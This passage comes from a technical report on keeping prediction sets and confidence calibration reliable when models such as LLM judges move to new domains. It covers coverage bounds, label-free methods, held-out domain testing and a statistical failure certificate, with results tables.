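2. If the prediction is right, the set then includes the true class too. The extra risk is therefore no greater than the classifier's error rate on the target, which is at most its average ramp loss there. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 when the true class's score leads by at least 1, and in between for smaller leads.
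3. If moving an input by one unit changes the lead by at most $L$, and the inputs move by an average distance $\rho$, the average ramp loss rises by at most $L\rho$.

Together these give

$$\text{target coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - (\text{source ramp loss}) - L\rho.$$

For example, with a goal of 80%, a source loss of 0.10, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the guaranteed coverage is 60%. The distance the inputs within each class may move, like $d$, has to come from outside knowledge. A limit on this distance is natural for sensor noise but harder to define for text. The bound also subtracts the source loss even when there is no shift, whereas the error of the weighted curve is zero when $d = 0$. However, the bound needs neither importance weights nor overlap.

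The basic method's coverage also can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, because its sets normally contain one class or none. The researchers therefore tested a version that replaces the predicted label with a random class whenever the classifier is uncertain. This can only raise the cutoff and enlarge the sets. They tune the uncertainty threshold on labeled source data.

They compared both versions with ECP, a method from Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, which adjusts conformal scores according to the model's own uncertainty. Kasa and colleagues report that their methods nearly match fully supervised ones, but Siahkali and colleagues point out that such heuristics have no analytical guarantee. These are coverage rates on images with added noise and changed appearance, where the goal was 80%:

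| Images | Noise | Source labels | Predicted labels | Predicted and random labels | ECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6 | 37% | 51% | 76% | 80% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 24% | 33% | 53% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 52% | 49% | 91% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% | 29% | 78% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 93% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 86% | 84% |

Predicted labels alone were often worse than ordinary source calibration. Random labels helped a lot but could make the sets needlessly large. On CIFAR-100 with little noise, the sets averaged 15 classes, compared with 6 when the cutoff came from target labels. No label-free method was close to 80% everywhere, and the operators could not have told from the images which method would fall short.

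### What ungraded data can reveal

Operators can measure how easily a domain classifier separates the two sets of inputs. If it separates them almost perfectly, it is doubtful that the sets overlap in the chosen features. If it can't separate them, the mix of inputs has barely changed, as far as those features show. Neither result shows whether the model is as accurate as before. In the example, the classifier gives the same output whether accuracy on hard questions is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

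They can also compare the two distributions of confidence. A large change is a good reason to check whether the prompt or answer format has changed. The shift from 0.149 to 0.732 in Kim and Kang's tests, for example, would be obvious in a histogram. But a change may be harmless. When Finlay and colleagues moved their 30B model from mathematics to GPQA, its confidence fell along with its accuracy, and its ECE hardly changed. Calibration can also be poor when the distributions match, as in Target B, which has exactly the same confidences as the source but a calibration error of 1/2.

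Afrin and Shihab checked whether such measurements predicted a judge's Brier score on the target after calibration. Neither the distance between the two confidence distributions nor the effective sample size was reliably associated with the score. The interval for effective sample size was too wide to support much of a conclusion, probably because nearly all the transfers had almost equal weights.

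### Holding out one graded domain at a time

Operators with grades from several domains can rehearse the move to a new one:

1. Choose one graded domain and hide its grades.
2. Fit the calibrator with grades from the other domains and, if the method uses them, the ungraded inputs from the hidden domain.
3. Reveal the grades and measure the calibration error.
4. Repeat with each domain in turn.

Unlike the checks on ungraded data, this test can reveal a change in the link between confidence and correctness. If the operators use weighting, the gap between the weighted and true curves also suggests a realistic size for the average change at each confidence level.

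The results apply to the new domain only if it resembles the others. If eight domains are graded and a ninth is drawn at random from the same pool, the ninth has about a one-in-nine chance of being the worst. But operators rarely choose domains at random. They may lack medical grades because medicine needs expert graders, and subjects that need expert graders may also be harder for the model.

Afrin and Shihab tried to predict which held-out domains would have high error after calibration. Their full set of predictors had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the actual error, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and the accuracy gap alone had only 0.10. Both predictions used 16 grades from the held-out domain, so a prediction without grades could well be worse.

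### The failure certificate

With some target grades, operators can try to prove that a calibrator has failed. Afrin and Shihab's failure certificate starts from the fact that calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Let $A_s$ and $A_t$ be the accuracies in the two domains, and $C_s$ and $C_t$ the average adjusted confidences. Then

$$\text{target calibration error} \ge |A_t - C_t| \ge |A_t - A_s| - |C_t - C_s| - |A_s - C_s|.$$

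For example, suppose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.55 while average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. The calibration error is then at least $0.25 - 0.05 - 0 = 0.20$.

Since the operators know these averages only from samples, the certificate subtracts a margin for sampling error. With $n$ graded answers from each domain, $K$ candidate calibrators and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the margin is

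$$6\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}.$$

If the result is still above a chosen tolerance, we can conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that the calibrator has failed. A result below the tolerance doesn't show that the calibrator has succeeded, because the certificate can't detect errors that cancel in the average, as in Target B.

Afrin and Shihab tested it with six calibrators, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.10, on artificial populations built from real judge records. The last column gives the margin for a simpler test, which applies the same kind of statistical bound directly to $|A_t - C_t|$ on the graded target answers.

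| Graded answers per domain | Certificate's margin | Harmful transfers detected | Margin of the direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.89 | 0% | 0.59 |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0% | 0.29 |
| 512 | 0.47 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 12.8% | 0.10 |

The certificate missed 87.2% of the transfers whose true calibration error was above 0.10, even with 1,024 graded answers from each domain. It triggers only when the accuracy gap exceeds the change in average confidence by more than 0.43, even if the calibrator is perfect on the source domain. With the 16 or fewer graded target answers available in the real data, it flagged none of 2,688 cases. Those grades were more useful for fitting a temperature.

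Much of this weakness arises because the certificate uses source data, so it has to estimate several averages and allow for error in each, although $|A_t - C_t|$ involves only the target. The direct test would reach the same margin of 0.33 with about 100 graded target answers and no source grades. It also misses errors that cancel. To find those, operators have to compare confidence with accuracy separately at each confidence level, which takes more grades.
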